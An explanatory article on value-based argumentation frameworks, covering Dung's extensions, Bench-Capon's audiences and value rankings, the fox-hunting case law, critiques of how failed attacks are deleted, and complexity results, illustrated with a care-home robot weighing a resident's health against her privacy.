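# Value-based argumentation for weighing moral principles in artificial agents

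## What problem is value-based argumentation meant to solve?

Value-based argumentation is a formal method for reasoning about disputes in which people agree on the facts but disagree about what to do. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, introduced it in 2002. It comes from artificial intelligence and law, a field that builds computer models of legal reasoning. The method treats a dispute as a set of arguments that attack one another, links each argument to a value it serves, such as life or privacy, and uses a ranking of the values to work out which arguments survive. Researchers have since used it to model court decisions, political debates and moral problems, including the choices of artificial agents that must weigh moral principles against each other.

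In an invented example of the problem, a care-home robot detects a resident falling in her room. She gets up, says she is fine and asks the robot not to tell her daughter, who would worry and might press for closer supervision. Nobody disputes what happened, but the resident's health is a reason to tell the daughter, who knows her medical history and could get her to a doctor, while her privacy is a reason to keep quiet.

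The simplest way to program the robot is with a fixed rule. "Report every fall to the family" would make it message the daughter about a stumble onto a cushion, even if the resident can decide for herself and has asked it not to. "Never pass on what a resident asks you to keep private" would keep it silent about a blow to the head in a woman who takes blood thinners. A programmer can add exceptions for when the resident objects, when she hits her head, or when she has already hidden three falls that month. But each exception settles in advance how far privacy should yield to health, and eventually a resident will fall in circumstances the exceptions don't cover.

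Logicians have a looser kind of rule for this, called a defeasible rule. A strict rule holds whenever its conditions do (emus are birds), while a defeasible rule holds unless a contrary rule, example or circumstance defeats it. *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013) uses the stock example that birds typically fly. "Report falls" and "respect requests for privacy" are both sensible defeasible rules, but in the robot's case both apply and they conflict, so the programmer needs a way to decide which gives way. Many systems add a priority between the rules, but this leaves open where the priority comes from. Bench-Capon's *The Missing Link Revisited* makes this complaint about a well-known model of legal reasoning by Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor. An analyst can read the priorities off a court's decision once it has ruled, but it is unclear what would supply them beforehand.

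The other obvious approach is to learn from experience. Engineers could collect thousands of past falls, record what good carers did, and fit a set of weights, which are numbers that set how much each feature of a situation counts. For this fall the system returns 0.62 in favour of telling, so the robot tells. Over many falls such a system might well choose better than any rule its makers could write. But the resident wants to know why the robot broke her confidence, and a score of 0.62 gives her no reason that she could dispute. The manager of the home cannot see whether the score reflects the fall or how often the daughter phones, and so does not know what to correct.

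Value-based argumentation is meant to keep the reasons on both sides visible and show which one prevailed and why. This requires an account of how conflicting reasons affect one another, which Bench-Capon adopted from an earlier theory.

### Arguments that attack each other

Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist at the Asian Institute of Technology in Bangkok, developed the theory. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to formalise the old saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. His opening example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. One blames the other's government for blocking talks, because it does not recognise his own. The other replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise his either, and at this point neither can win. Then the first speaker adds that the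 other government is a terrorist one, which would justify refusing to recognise it. Nobody answers that, so his original complaint stands again.

Dung ignores the content of arguments and considers only which arguments attack which. An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs drawn from it; the pair (A, B) means that A attacks B. It can be drawn as a diagram, with dots for arguments and arrows for attacks. The robot's case starts with two arguments, Tell ("inform the daughter, for the sake of the resident's health") and Silence ("say nothing, for the sake of her privacy"). The robot cannot act on both, so each attacks the other.

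Dung then builds up, in a few steps, a definition of which arguments a rational person could accept.

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks an argument in it.
- A set S defends an argument A if, for every argument that attacks A, some member of S attacks that attacker. Dung calls A "acceptable with respect to S".
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.
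- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is as large as possible, in the sense that no larger admissible set contains it.

Every framework has at least one preferred extension, though it may be the empty set. Dung also defines a more cautious notion, the grounded extension. If S is a set of arguments, F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. In a finite framework, one finds the grounded extension by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly until the set stops changing. The first round adds the arguments that have no attackers, and each later round adds the arguments defended by those already in the set.

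Suppose a nurse has examined the resident and taken charge of her care. This gives a third argument, Nurse ("the staff are already looking after her, so telling the daughter would do nothing for her health"), which attacks Tell. Nothing attacks Nurse, so the first round gives {Nurse}. Nurse attacks Tell, the only attacker of Silence, so the second round gives {Nurse, Silence}, and a third round changes nothing. This set is the grounded extension and the only preferred extension. The framework has the same structure as Dung's quarrel, with Nurse replacing the accusation of terrorism.

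Without the nurse, the set {Tell} is admissible because Tell attacks its only attacker, and {Silence} is admissible for the same reason. The set containing both is not conflict-free, so there are two preferred extensions, one for each course of action. The grounded extension is empty because its construction starts from unattacked arguments, and here there are none. Dung illustrates this kind of standoff with the "Nixon diamond", a textbook puzzle in which Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker and an anti-pacifist because he is a Republican. A cautious reasoner concludes nothing about Nixon's pacifism, while a bolder one may accept either conclusion.

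The same kind of standoff can arise in larger frameworks. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) includes a proof that a finite framework in which no argument attacks itself can have several preferred extensions only if it contains an even-length cycle of attacks. The two-way attack between Tell and Silence is the shortest such cycle. A framework of this kind identifies the positions that someone could defend but often gives no reason to prefer one of them.

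### Facts, actions and audiences

Observation can settle some conflicts between arguments. In one of Bench-Capon's examples, a proposition and its negation attack each other, the other arguments leave the matter open, and he remarks that only observation can settle it. Similarly, if the robot's camera had a poor view and the disagreement were about whether the resident fell or merely sat down hard, someone could examine her or find a witness. Observation can't settle the conflict between Tell and Silence, because no facts are missing.

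Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world and is at fault if it does not, whereas a person with a desire wants the world to change to fit it. Searle draws two consequences from this in *¿Por qué no hay ninguna lógica deductiva de la razón práctica?* (2011), a Spanish translation of a chapter of his *Rationality in Action* (2001). First, people can knowingly and consistently want something and also want its opposite, which they cannot do with beliefs. Oedipus might want to marry Jocasta because she is beautiful and clever, and want not to because she snores. Second, reasons for acting do not compel in the way that proofs do. Someone who believes p, and believes that p implies q, is committed to believing q. But a passenger who wants a less crowded metro carriage, and believes that killing everyone else in it would achieve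 this, is not committed to wanting them dead.

Searle's examples here concern a single mind, but *Value-based Argumentation*, a 2021 survey by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, applies the idea to disagreement between people. There is one world with one past, so a dispute about fact has a right answer, which complete information should reveal, and letting one's values influence that answer would be wishful thinking. There are many possible futures, however, and people's actions help decide which one happens. Two people who know everything relevant may therefore still want different futures, and Searle held that perfectly rational agents with perfect information would still disagree for this reason.

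That is easier to accept for ice cream, one of the survey's examples, than for care homes. Anyone who thinks there is a correct ranking of health and privacy will say that one party to the robot's dilemma is mistaken, even if no observation could show it. But the method needs only a weaker premise, that facts and logic alone do not settle disagreements between reasonable people, who must act anyway.

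Value-based argumentation takes its account of how people are persuaded without proof from Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher with a background in jurisprudence. His central claim in *The New Rhetoric*, written with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, was that an argument's success depends partly on its audience. In a passage that Atkinson and Bench-Capon quote, Perelman says that people who oppose each other over a decision have not committed "some error of logic or calculation". They differ over which rule applies, what ends to consider, what the values mean and how to read the facts. Bench-Capon's standard illustration is income tax, which one side would raise to promote equality and the other would lower to promote enterprise. Each side may accept that the other's policy would have its promised effect and that the effect would be good, but they disagree about whether equality or enterprise matters more.

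In value-based argumentation, an "audience" is a person, group or agent identified by how it ranks the values. Perelman lists other ways audiences can differ. People who rank equality and enterprise identically can still disagree about what equality means or whether a given situation is unequal, and a ranking does not represent those disagreements.

### The fox and the purposes of the law

Courts must decide cases even when rules and precedents don't settle them, and they must give reasons. Judges often disagree in these decisions, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that almost a fifth of the US Supreme Court's decisions between 2000 and 2018 were five to four.

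The example that brought values into artificial intelligence and law is *Pierson v Post*, decided in 1805. Lodowick Post was hunting a fox with hounds across open land when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued and won before a local justice. Pierson took the case to the Supreme Court of Judicature, then New York's highest common-law court, which reversed the judgment.

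Both sides agreed that a fox is a wild animal and becomes property only when someone takes possession of it. Judge Tompkins, for the majority, held that pursuit alone is not possession. A hunter who had mortally wounded the fox and kept up the chase, or trapped it beyond escape, would have had a claim. The majority drew the line there partly "for the sake of certainty, and preserving peace and order in society". It reasoned that lawsuits would multiply if merely flushing out or chasing an animal gave a hunter the right to sue. Judge Livingston dissented. He argued that foxes ravage poultry yards, so killing them is a public benefit that the law should encourage, and that nobody would keep hounds and ride all day if "a saucy intruder" could take the prize at the end. He would have given the fox to a pursuer who had a reasonable prospect of catching it.

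The judges in the case argued from legal authorities as well as values. Tompkins treated the old authorities as decisive and offered certainty as a further reason, while Livingston claimed one of the same authorities, the jurist Barbeyrac, for his own side. Later writers in the field largely read the case as a pure clash of values, between clear law and useful activity. Neither judge denied that the other's purpose was good, and neither explicitly ranked the two purposes, so readers infer the ranking from the result.

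Donald Berman, a lawyer, and Carole Hafner, a computer scientist, used such purposes to reason about legal cases in a 1993 conference paper, *Representing Teleological Structure in Case Based Legal Reasoning* ("teleological" means "to do with purposes"). Programs of the time compared cases by their factors, features that favour one side or the other. Bench-Capon recalls in *Special Issue in Memory of Carole Hafner* that the question was what to do when no precedent matches. Berman and Hafner considered *Pierson* together with two other cases, which Bench-Capon retells in *The Missing Link Revisited*. In *Keeble v Hickeringill*, a man who earned his living by luring wild ducks to his pond won against a neighbour who had maliciously scared them off with guns. In *Young v Hitchens*, a commercial fisherman had almost closed a net half a mile long when a rival slipped through the gap and took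 the fish.

Comparing factors does not settle who should win in *Young*, because it identifies the relevant similarities and differences between cases without showing which of them should count. The rival can cite *Pierson*, since the fisherman had not yet caught the fish. The fisherman can answer that, unlike Post, he was earning a living, and that in *Keeble* a man earning a living won without having caught anything. The rival can reply that the pond in *Keeble* belonged to the plaintiff and that the defendant there acted out of malice, whereas he himself was competing for trade.

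The argument can be taken further by considering the purposes the judges gave. The court in *Keeble* protected the duck hunter because his trade supplied the nation's markets, which was worth some loss of certainty. In *Young* the same fish reach the market whoever lands them, so this reason does not apply. The need for a clear rule about possession still does, and it favours the rival, as it favoured Pierson. The rival won the case.

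The outcomes of the three cases were already known, so explaining them is a weak test of whether purposes can predict a ruling. Bench-Capon concedes that the choice of factors strongly affects the result. In *Pierson*, no factor on Berman and Hafner's list favours the hunter, yet a judge dissented. The list doesn't account for the dissent because it omits the social value of killing foxes. Bench-Capon calls a decision rational only in the sense that one can give reasons for it, and he accepts that purposes and their relative importance vary between jurisdictions and over time.

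Bench-Capon's *The Missing Link Revisited* (1999) connected Berman and Hafner's purposes with Perelman's audiences. His *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) joined both to Dung's theory, and the 2003 paper on persuasion developed this combination. The framework keeps Dung's arguments and attacks but gives each argument a value. An attack fails when the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. In an example from Atkinson and Bench-Capon, Sarah cannot afford both a new car and a holiday. The argument for the car attacks the argument for the holiday, but if she cares more about the holiday, she can ignore the attack and keep driving her old car. In a care home that ranks health above privacy, Silence still conflicts with Tell but no longer defeats it, so the robot informs the daughter. If the home ranks privacy above health, the robot keeps the secret.

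## How does a ranking of values decide which arguments stand?

Dung's framework consists of arguments and the attacks between them. Bench-Capon adds three parts to form a value-based argumentation framework (VAF), written (AR, attacks, V, val, P).

- AR, the set of arguments, and "attacks" are as in Dung's theory, except that AR must be finite and no argument may attack itself. The robot's case starts with Tell and Silence, which attack each other.
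- V is a non-empty set of values, here health and privacy.
- The function val gives each argument exactly one value. Tell has the value health, and Silence has the value privacy.
- P is the set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values. Two values allow two strict rankings, health first and privacy first.

In Bench-Capon's 2002 version, the fifth part was a single ranking of values. The 2003 version replaces it with a set of audiences, so that the parties to a dispute can agree on the arguments, the attacks and the value behind each argument, and differ only in how they rank the values.

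The ranking has no numbers, so a care home can put health above privacy without saying how far above. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, warn against confusing values with measures of an argument's strength, certainty or probability. Bench-Capon also expects a framework to have far fewer values than arguments, because then one choice between values settles many attacks. If every argument had its own value, the ranking would just list which argument beats which, and an audience could favour whatever it liked. With twenty arguments and two values, a home that puts health first has to do so every time the two conflict.

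The ranking affects the arguments through one rule:

A defeats B for an audience if and only if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's.

Under this rule, an attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. It therefore succeeds when both arguments have the same value or when the audience has no view on which value matters more. *From Contexts to Values* (2026) describes a suppressed attack as "deleted, not reversed", so the attacked argument attacks back only if it already had an attack of its own.

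### Running the procedure

Removing the failed attacks leaves an ordinary Dung framework, and Bench-Capon gives a short procedure for evaluating it for a chosen audience.

1. Delete every attack that fails for this audience. The remaining attacks are defeats.
2. Accept every argument that nothing defeats.
3. Remove the arguments that the accepted ones defeat, together with any defeats those arguments would have inflicted.
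4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the arguments that remain, until none are left.

If the home puts health first, step 1 deletes the attack from Silence on Tell, step 2 accepts Tell and step 3 removes Silence. If it puts privacy first, the same steps accept Silence and remove Tell.

Now suppose a nurse has examined the resident, which brings back the argument Nurse. It attacks Tell, and its value is fact, a special value that every audience ranks first. With health next and privacy last, the attack from Silence on Tell still fails, but the attack from Nurse succeeds. The first round accepts Nurse and removes Tell, and the second accepts Silence, because only Tell defeated it. With privacy above health, the first round accepts both Nurse and Silence. Both homes now keep the secret. The home that cares most about health has the same priorities as before, but it has learned that telling the daughter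 would not serve them.

Bench-Capon treats fact as a value so that the same rule can cover it, though he does not think it really is one. If an audience could rank health above fact, the attack from Nurse would fail, and the robot would phone the daughter for the sake of the resident's health while accepting that the call would not help it. That would be wishful thinking, since people may choose between health and privacy but not whether the nurse has visited.

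A lot therefore depends on which arguments get the label "fact". Nurse combines an observation, that the staff are looking after the resident, with a judgement, that the daughter could add nothing. Because both carry the label, no appeal to health or privacy can defeat Nurse, and only another factual argument can. Suppose the resident takes blood thinners, and her daughter knows this but the home's records do not show it. This gives a new argument, Medicines, which also has the value fact and attacks Nurse. If health comes before privacy, the first round accepts Medicines and removes Nurse, the second accepts Tell and removes Silence, and the robot makes the call after all. If the home ranks privacy above health, the robot still says nothing.

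Facts can also be in dispute. Suppose someone argues that the nurse's log entry is about a different resident and that nobody has examined this one. This argument and Nurse attack each other, and both attacks succeed because both arguments have the value fact. For a home that puts health above privacy there are again two preferred extensions, one in which the nurse came and the robot stays silent, and one in which she did not and the robot tells. Bench-Capon is mainly interested in persuasion, so he lets the person being persuaded settle doubtful facts in whatever way suits them, since an argument that survives this is persuasive. A robot in a care home has to find out which facts are true. The framework also doesn't represent how sure anyone is of a fact. Once a modeller labels a doubtful sensor reading as a fact, it outranks health as firmly as a doctor's examination would.

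### Why each audience gets one answer

Bench-Capon proves that a framework has exactly one non-empty preferred extension for a given audience, provided that no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments that promote the same value. Tell and Silence form a cycle because they attack each other, but they promote different values, so the condition holds.

The proof first shows that no cycle of defeats is left once the attacks that fail under the ranking are removed. By assumption, the arguments in any cycle of attacks have at least two different values, one of which ranks lowest. Somewhere in the cycle, an argument with the lowest value must attack one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, and removing it breaks the cycle.

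Without cycles the procedure cannot get stuck. A chain that runs from any argument back to one that defeats it, then to one that defeats that, and so on, can never return to an earlier argument, since that would complete a cycle. There are only finitely many arguments, so the chain must end at one that nothing defeats, and the first round accepts that argument.

There is also no choice to make at any step. Suppose a preferred extension left out an argument that nothing defeats. If that argument defeated a member of the extension, the extension could not defend that member. If it defeated none, the extension could be enlarged by adding it. A preferred extension must defend all its members and cannot be enlarged, so it must contain the argument and leave out whatever the argument defeats. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining arguments until none are left.

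The grounded extension and the preferred extension are the same set here, so a cautious reasoner and a bold one must draw the same conclusions, unlike in the first section. Bench-Capon and colleagues point out that this set is also a stable extension, meaning that it defeats every argument outside it. If a manager asks why the robot rejected an argument, the robot can therefore always name an accepted argument that defeated it. Computing the set is quick, because the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks. In an ordinary Dung framework, by contrast, deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

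The theorem's usefulness depends on how often the condition about cycles holds. Bench-Capon thinks the condition is not a severe restriction. He compares an odd cycle within one value to a paradox, in which nothing is acceptable, and considers an even one a dilemma that people should resolve before they bring values into the argument. He even calls a cycle within one value a sure sign of flawed reasoning. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) includes the condition in its definition of a value-based system.

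But sound reasoning can also produce such a cycle. After a bad fall, one argument supports taking the resident to hospital, where doctors can scan her head, and another supports keeping her at home, away from hospital infections. Each attacks the other and both serve her health, so ranking health against privacy does not settle the choice. A modeller could split health into protection from injury and protection from infection, and the theorem would apply again, but the home would then have to rank those two values as well.

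### What happens when two values tie

The proof assumes that one value in each cycle ranks lowest, which may not be true if the audience leaves some values unranked. Bench-Capon's 2003 definition allows this because it requires preferences to be consistent (if health ranks above privacy and privacy above convenience, then health ranks above convenience) but does not require a preference between every two values. Bench-Capon and colleagues later stated the result only for audiences with a complete strict ranking, noting that it does not hold for audiences in general.

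Suppose the managers of the home regard health and privacy as equally important. According to *Choosing the Lens* (2026), when two arguments attack each other, both attacks succeed exactly when the audience prefers neither value. Tell and Silence therefore defeat each other. No argument is undefeated, so the procedure has no starting point, and the preferred extensions are {Tell} and {Silence}, the same as without values.

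A tie between values can also leave an audience with no accepted arguments. Suppose A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, where A and B serve health and C serves privacy. If the two values tie, all three attacks succeed and the only preferred extension is the empty set. Ranking either value above the other would break the cycle, and some arguments would be accepted.

To avoid this, the managers need a strict ranking only of the values that meet in a cycle. But arguments for rival actions normally attack each other, so the values behind them meet in a cycle, and these are often the hardest values to rank. Bench-Capon and colleagues represent an undecided audience by all the complete rankings that agree with the preferences it does have. For the managers, these rankings put either health or privacy first. This sets out their options, but someone still has to pick one for the robot.

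### Accepting an argument and its attacker

So far in the robot's case, privacy has been a reason for the rival action of saying nothing. A modeller can also add it as an objection to telling. This argument, Breach ("telling the daughter would break the resident's confidence"), has the value privacy and attacks Tell. Tell does not attack Breach, because telling the daughter would still break the resident's confidence even if it benefited the resident's health.

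If the home puts health first, the attack from Breach fails and the procedure deletes it. Nothing then defeats Tell or Breach, so the accepted set contains both. Bench-Capon's definitions allow this because a set is conflict-free for an audience if every attack between its members fails.

Amgoud and Vesic (2011), in *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, object that an accepted set is meant to be a coherent point of view, so it should not contain both an argument and its attacker. They attribute this problem to deleting failed attacks, which loses the information that the two arguments conflict. It arises only with one-way attacks. When the attacks run both ways, as between Tell and Silence, the preferred argument's attack succeeds and rules out the other argument.

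Their example of the danger is about belief, but it can be adapted to the care home. Suppose the camera shows that the resident fell. Someone also holds that a fall would have left a bruise, and that she has no bruise. Together, these two claims support an argument that she did not fall, which attacks the argument that she did. The camera evidence is more certain, so the attack fails, and deleting the attack allows an accepted set that contains both "she fell" and "she did not fall".

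Such a contradiction would be a serious problem for a system that reasons about facts. Amgoud and Vesic say that the problem affects VAFs too, because a VAF is a special case of the preference-based frameworks they criticise. In a VAF, however, all factual arguments share the value "fact", so no attack between two of them fails. As long as the modeller labels the factual arguments correctly, ranking the values cannot produce this contradiction. It can still produce a set like {Tell, Breach}, which contains both a reason for an action and a reason against it.

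Amgoud and Vesic keep every attack and use preferences to compare whole sets of arguments. Any set without internal attacks beats any set that has them, and when an argument attacks a stronger one, the stronger one wins. They prove that, for stable extensions, this gives the same result as reversing each failed attack and then applying Dung's theory. With health first, Tell would defeat Breach, and the accepted set would be {Tell}. The audience would still get a single answer, because a reversed attack always runs from a higher value to a lower one and so cannot create a cycle.

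Another approach, in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018), uses defeats to decide which arguments win but tests for conflict with the original attacks, so no acceptable set can contain both an argument and its attacker. This relies on the internal structure of arguments, and the robot's arguments have no internal structure. Applying the test to them directly would give two preferred extensions, {Tell} and {Breach}, and the home's ranking would no longer decide between them. Deleting attacks remains the most common method, according to *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation Under a Claim-Centric View* (2022), which also records the criticism that this can let conflicting arguments stand together.

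Defenders of value-based argumentation reply that accepting a practical argument is different from believing a statement. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, hold that the ban on internal conflict suits claims of truth but not many common cases of argument. Bench-Capon and colleagues read a set that contains x and its attacker y as "even though y, I will accept x". In the care home example, this means telling the daughter even though it breaks a confidence. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call an argument "ineffective" if nothing defeats it but its attack on a preferred argument fails. The audience acknowledges an ineffective argument but does not act on it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that Amgoud and Vesic's approach treats such arguments the same as defeated ones.

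In the 2007 paper, the arguments to act on are the accepted ones that "do not fail in any of their attacks". Read literally, this rule gives the wrong result once the nurse has come. A home that puts health first accepts Nurse and Silence, but Silence's attack on Tell has failed, so the rule stops the robot from acting on Silence. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's survey avoids the problem by removing defeated arguments, and all attacks on them, before marking any argument as ineffective. Nurse defeats Tell, so Tell is removed along with Silence's attack on it, which leaves Silence with no failed attacks.

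The choice between deletion and reversal can also change what the robot does. Suppose the staff want to post the news on the family's shared page to save themselves phone calls, and the home ranks health above privacy and privacy above convenience. Breach now attacks both Tell and the argument for posting. Under deletion, Breach loses to Tell but still defeats the argument for posting, so the robot tells only the daughter. Under reversal, Tell defeats both Breach and Silence, so nothing stops the posting and the whole family gets the news. A modeller can prevent this by writing a separate privacy objection for each disclosure, but under reversal the result depends on someone remembering to do so.

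Atkinson and Bench-Capon also use overridden reasons to break a tie, in a model of a British debate about how to reduce road deaths. The government can install speed cameras, which intrude on privacy, or educate motorists, which costs money. If it ranks saving lives above both freedom and its budget, the arguments for the two policies attack each other, and the ranking does not settle which one stands because both are based on life. Atkinson and Bench-Capon lean towards education, because the objection about freedom is then no longer accepted alongside a policy that it attacks. But education overrides the objection about cost in the same way, so unless there is so much spare money that nobody would raise that objection, the government must also decide whether it would rather override freedom or its budget.

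## What must people who rank values differently still agree on?

So far, each verdict has depended on one audience's ranking of values. One can also run the procedure for every possible ranking and compare the results. An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, subjectively acceptable if some audiences accept it and others do not, and indefensible if none does.

When the robot has only Tell and Silence, both are subjectively acceptable, because each is accepted under one of the two rankings. After the nurse's visit, both homes accept Nurse and Silence, which makes both arguments objectively acceptable and Tell indefensible. The homes agree because every audience ranks fact first. But people can also be bound to agree when no fact settles the matter, and Bench-Capon regarded this as the main result of his 2002 paper.

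### Agreement from a circle of attacks

Suppose the home is deciding whether to shut the resident's bedroom door at night, and has three arguments to consider.

- Door (privacy): shut the door, because nobody should be able to watch her sleep.
- Risk (health): behind a shut door, a fall could go unnoticed until morning. This attacks Door.
- Camera (health): put a camera in the room, so that the night staff would see a fall. This attacks Risk.

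Door also attacks Camera, because a camera would let the staff watch her sleep. The attacks therefore form a cycle, and Door is the only argument in the cycle that serves privacy.

If the home ranks privacy first, Risk's attack on Door fails. Nothing else attacks Door, so the home accepts it. Door defeats Camera, the only argument attacking Risk, so the home accepts Risk too. The home shuts the door, uses no camera and tolerates the risk.

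If the home ranks health first, Door's attack on Camera fails, so the home accepts Camera. Camera defeats Risk, since both serve health, and no remaining argument can defeat Door. The home therefore shuts the door and installs a camera.

These are the only strict rankings of two values, so Door is objectively acceptable, while Camera and Risk are subjectively acceptable. The proof uses only the pattern of attacks and values, so it holds for any three arguments that attack each other in a circle when exactly two share a value. The argument with the other value is accepted under either ranking.

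Bench-Capon extends the result to longer circles with two values. Such a circle can be divided into runs of neighbouring arguments that share a value, and any argument that comes straight after a run of even length is objectively acceptable. If that argument's value ranks higher than the run's, the attack on it fails. If the run's value ranks higher, the attack on the run's first argument fails. The first argument then defeats the second, so the third is accepted, and so on. The last argument in an even run is therefore defeated and cannot defeat the one after it. In the bedroom example, Camera and Risk are the even run.

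When four arguments form a circle in which each attacks the next, and their two values alternate, Bench-Capon's *Agreeing to Differ* shows that audiences who rank the two values in opposite orders accept opposite pairs of arguments and agree on nothing. If the arguments with the same value are next to each other instead, both audiences accept the same pair.

Agreement can also arise with three values. A city-planning example in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* has six arguments, two for each of the values sustainability, the economy and traffic. One of the traffic arguments is attacked only by a sustainability argument, yet all six audiences, one for each ranking of the values, accept it. The only audience that accepts the attacking argument ranks traffic first, the economy second and sustainability last, so the attack fails for that audience.

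### How much the agreement is worth

The two homes agree to shut the door, but for different reasons, and only one of them has a camera. Dunne's *Uncontested Semantics for Value-Based Argumentation* therefore defines a stricter kind of agreement. An argument is uncontested if it belongs to a set of objectively acceptable arguments that can answer every attack on the set in Dung's original framework, before any ranking removes attacks. Door fails this test because it cannot answer Risk on its own. Nurse and Silence pass because Nurse defeats the only attacker of Silence, however health and privacy are ranked.

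Agreement on Door also depends on the list of arguments. If the room turns out to have no power supply for a camera, this defeats Camera. The home that puts health first must then accept Risk and leave the door open, so Door becomes only subjectively acceptable. Or someone may point out that with the door shut, the night staff will have to walk in on the resident to check on her. This objection also rests on privacy, so no ranking can block it, and if nobody answers it, Door is indefensible. Bench-Capon advises disputants who dislike an argument's status on which arguments to attack, and with which value, to change it. "Objectively acceptable" thus means acceptable under every ranking, given these arguments, and does not imply that the conclusion is morally right or would still be acceptable after a new objection.

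Agreement also depends on which values the modeller assigns to the arguments. If every argument had its own value, only arguments with no attackers would be objectively acceptable, because for any attacker, some audience would rank its value first. If the modeller had labelled Risk "prompt treatment" and Camera "peace of mind for the staff", an audience that put prompt treatment first would keep the door open, and the audiences would no longer all agree.

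The classification also assumes that people differ only in how they rank values. *From Contexts to Values* tests a similar assumption about situations in which different attacks succeed, and the mathematics is the same if each situation is replaced by a person. Suppose one manager thinks that all three attacks in the bedroom example succeed. A ranking cannot be circular, so this is possible only if all three arguments have the same value. Another manager thinks that Risk fails to defeat Door, which requires those two arguments to have different values. No single assignment of values fits both views, although each is consistent on its own.

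Such mismatches are common among random cases. With three arguments, value rankings can reproduce 54.9% of the possible patterns for one situation and 10.5% for two. With five arguments and two situations, they can reproduce an estimated 0.003%. Real disagreements are not random and presumably fit better, but a modeller should check that value rankings explain what two people think before working out what they must agree on.

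Requiring unanimity can also leave too little agreement to choose an action. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, imagine an autonomous vehicle that must either run over a pedestrian or swerve and scratch the car. They object that keeping only what every party accepts might support neither action, and call such a rule "often too conservative" for moral reasoning. They are criticising a related method, but objective acceptance has the same weakness. If life supports swerving and property supports driving on, an audience that ranks property first will accept driving on. A modeller may leave that audience out, since the set P need not contain every possible ranking. The remaining audiences then agree on swerving, but only because the modeller has already decided which moral views count.

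### Speed cameras under twenty-four rankings

The British road-deaths debate from the previous section shows how much people with different priorities can agree on. Besides life, freedom and budget, Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model of the debate includes compliance with speed limits as a value.

The three arguments for cameras are that they would save lives, that they would make motorists obey the limits, and that they would improve the budget if motorists went on speeding. The two arguments for educating motorists are that it would save lives and that it would improve compliance. Arguments for rival policies attack each other. The freedom objection attacks every argument for cameras, and the cost objection, which serves the budget, attacks both arguments for education. No argument attacks either objection.

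Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that motorists will slow down and that slower traffic will kill fewer people. The first assumption defeats the argument that cameras would bring in money. Each remaining argument for cameras survives if the value it promotes ranks above freedom, and each argument for education survives if its value ranks above budget. Five rankings give the following results.

| Ranking, highest first | Arguments that survive the objections | Policy |
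|---|---|---|
| Budget, life, freedom, compliance | Cameras for life | Cameras |
| Budget, freedom, life, compliance | None | Neither |
| Freedom, budget, life, compliance | None | Neither |
| Freedom, life, budget, compliance | Education for life | Education |
| Life, freedom, budget, compliance | Cameras for life, education for life | Tie |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon write that the third ranking leads to education, but this is a slip. Budget ranks above both life and compliance there, so the cost objection defeats both arguments for education. Moving life above budget, as in the fourth row, gives the result they describe.

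Of the 24 rankings, four lead to cameras, four to education and four to neither policy. The other twelve, which put life or compliance first, end in the same kind of tie as before, because each of these two values supports both policies.

No policy is objectively acceptable. Apart from the assumed facts, all 24 audiences accept only two arguments, the objections that cameras intrude on privacy and that education costs money. People who rank the values differently must agree on what each policy would sacrifice, but they may still choose different policies.

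Some people can agree on a policy without agreeing on a full ranking of values. For example, everyone who ranks freedom first and budget anywhere but second chooses education, however they order the rest. It also helps to know which disagreements affect whether an argument is accepted. In *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, Dunne and Bench-Capon call ranking one value above another critical for an argument if some audience with that ranking accepts the argument and no audience with the reverse ranking does. Ranking life above budget is critical for the argument that education would save lives. Two people who disagree about that argument should settle whether life ranks above budget before they discuss compliance.

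A change in the facts can change the reasons for a policy without changing the policy. If motorists keep speeding, a government with the first ranking in the table still installs cameras, but the only remaining argument for the cameras is the money they raise.

### The cost of checking everyone

The evaluation procedure is fast for one known audience. Checking all audiences is harder because k values allow k! strict rankings: 24 for four values, about 3.6 million for ten and more than two quintillion for twenty. Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding whether at least one audience accepts an argument is NP-complete, like the similar question about preferred extensions in Dung's frameworks. Anyone can still confirm a "yes" easily by testing one ranking under which the argument is accepted. Deciding whether every audience accepts an argument is coNP-complete, and one ranking under which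 the argument is rejected is enough to confirm a "no".

Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about audiences. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions, and the task is to find truth values for the variables that make at least one condition in every clause true.

1. For each variable, build a circle of four arguments that alternate between two values, one for "true" and one for "false". Ranking one of these above the other sets the variable.
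2. Add an argument for the formula and one for each clause. Every clause attacks the formula.
3. Let the arguments in the circles attack the clauses that their truth values would satisfy.

Some audience accepts the formula exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies it. To prove the other result, Dunne and Bench-Capon add one more argument, which only the formula attacks. Every audience accepts this argument exactly when no choice of truth values satisfies the formula.

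The construction uses two values for every variable, so it does not show that problems with few values are hard. A care home with four or five values can try every ranking. But Dunne reports that the hardness remains even when the attacks form a binary tree, and *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* includes a proof that it remains when no more than two arguments share a value.

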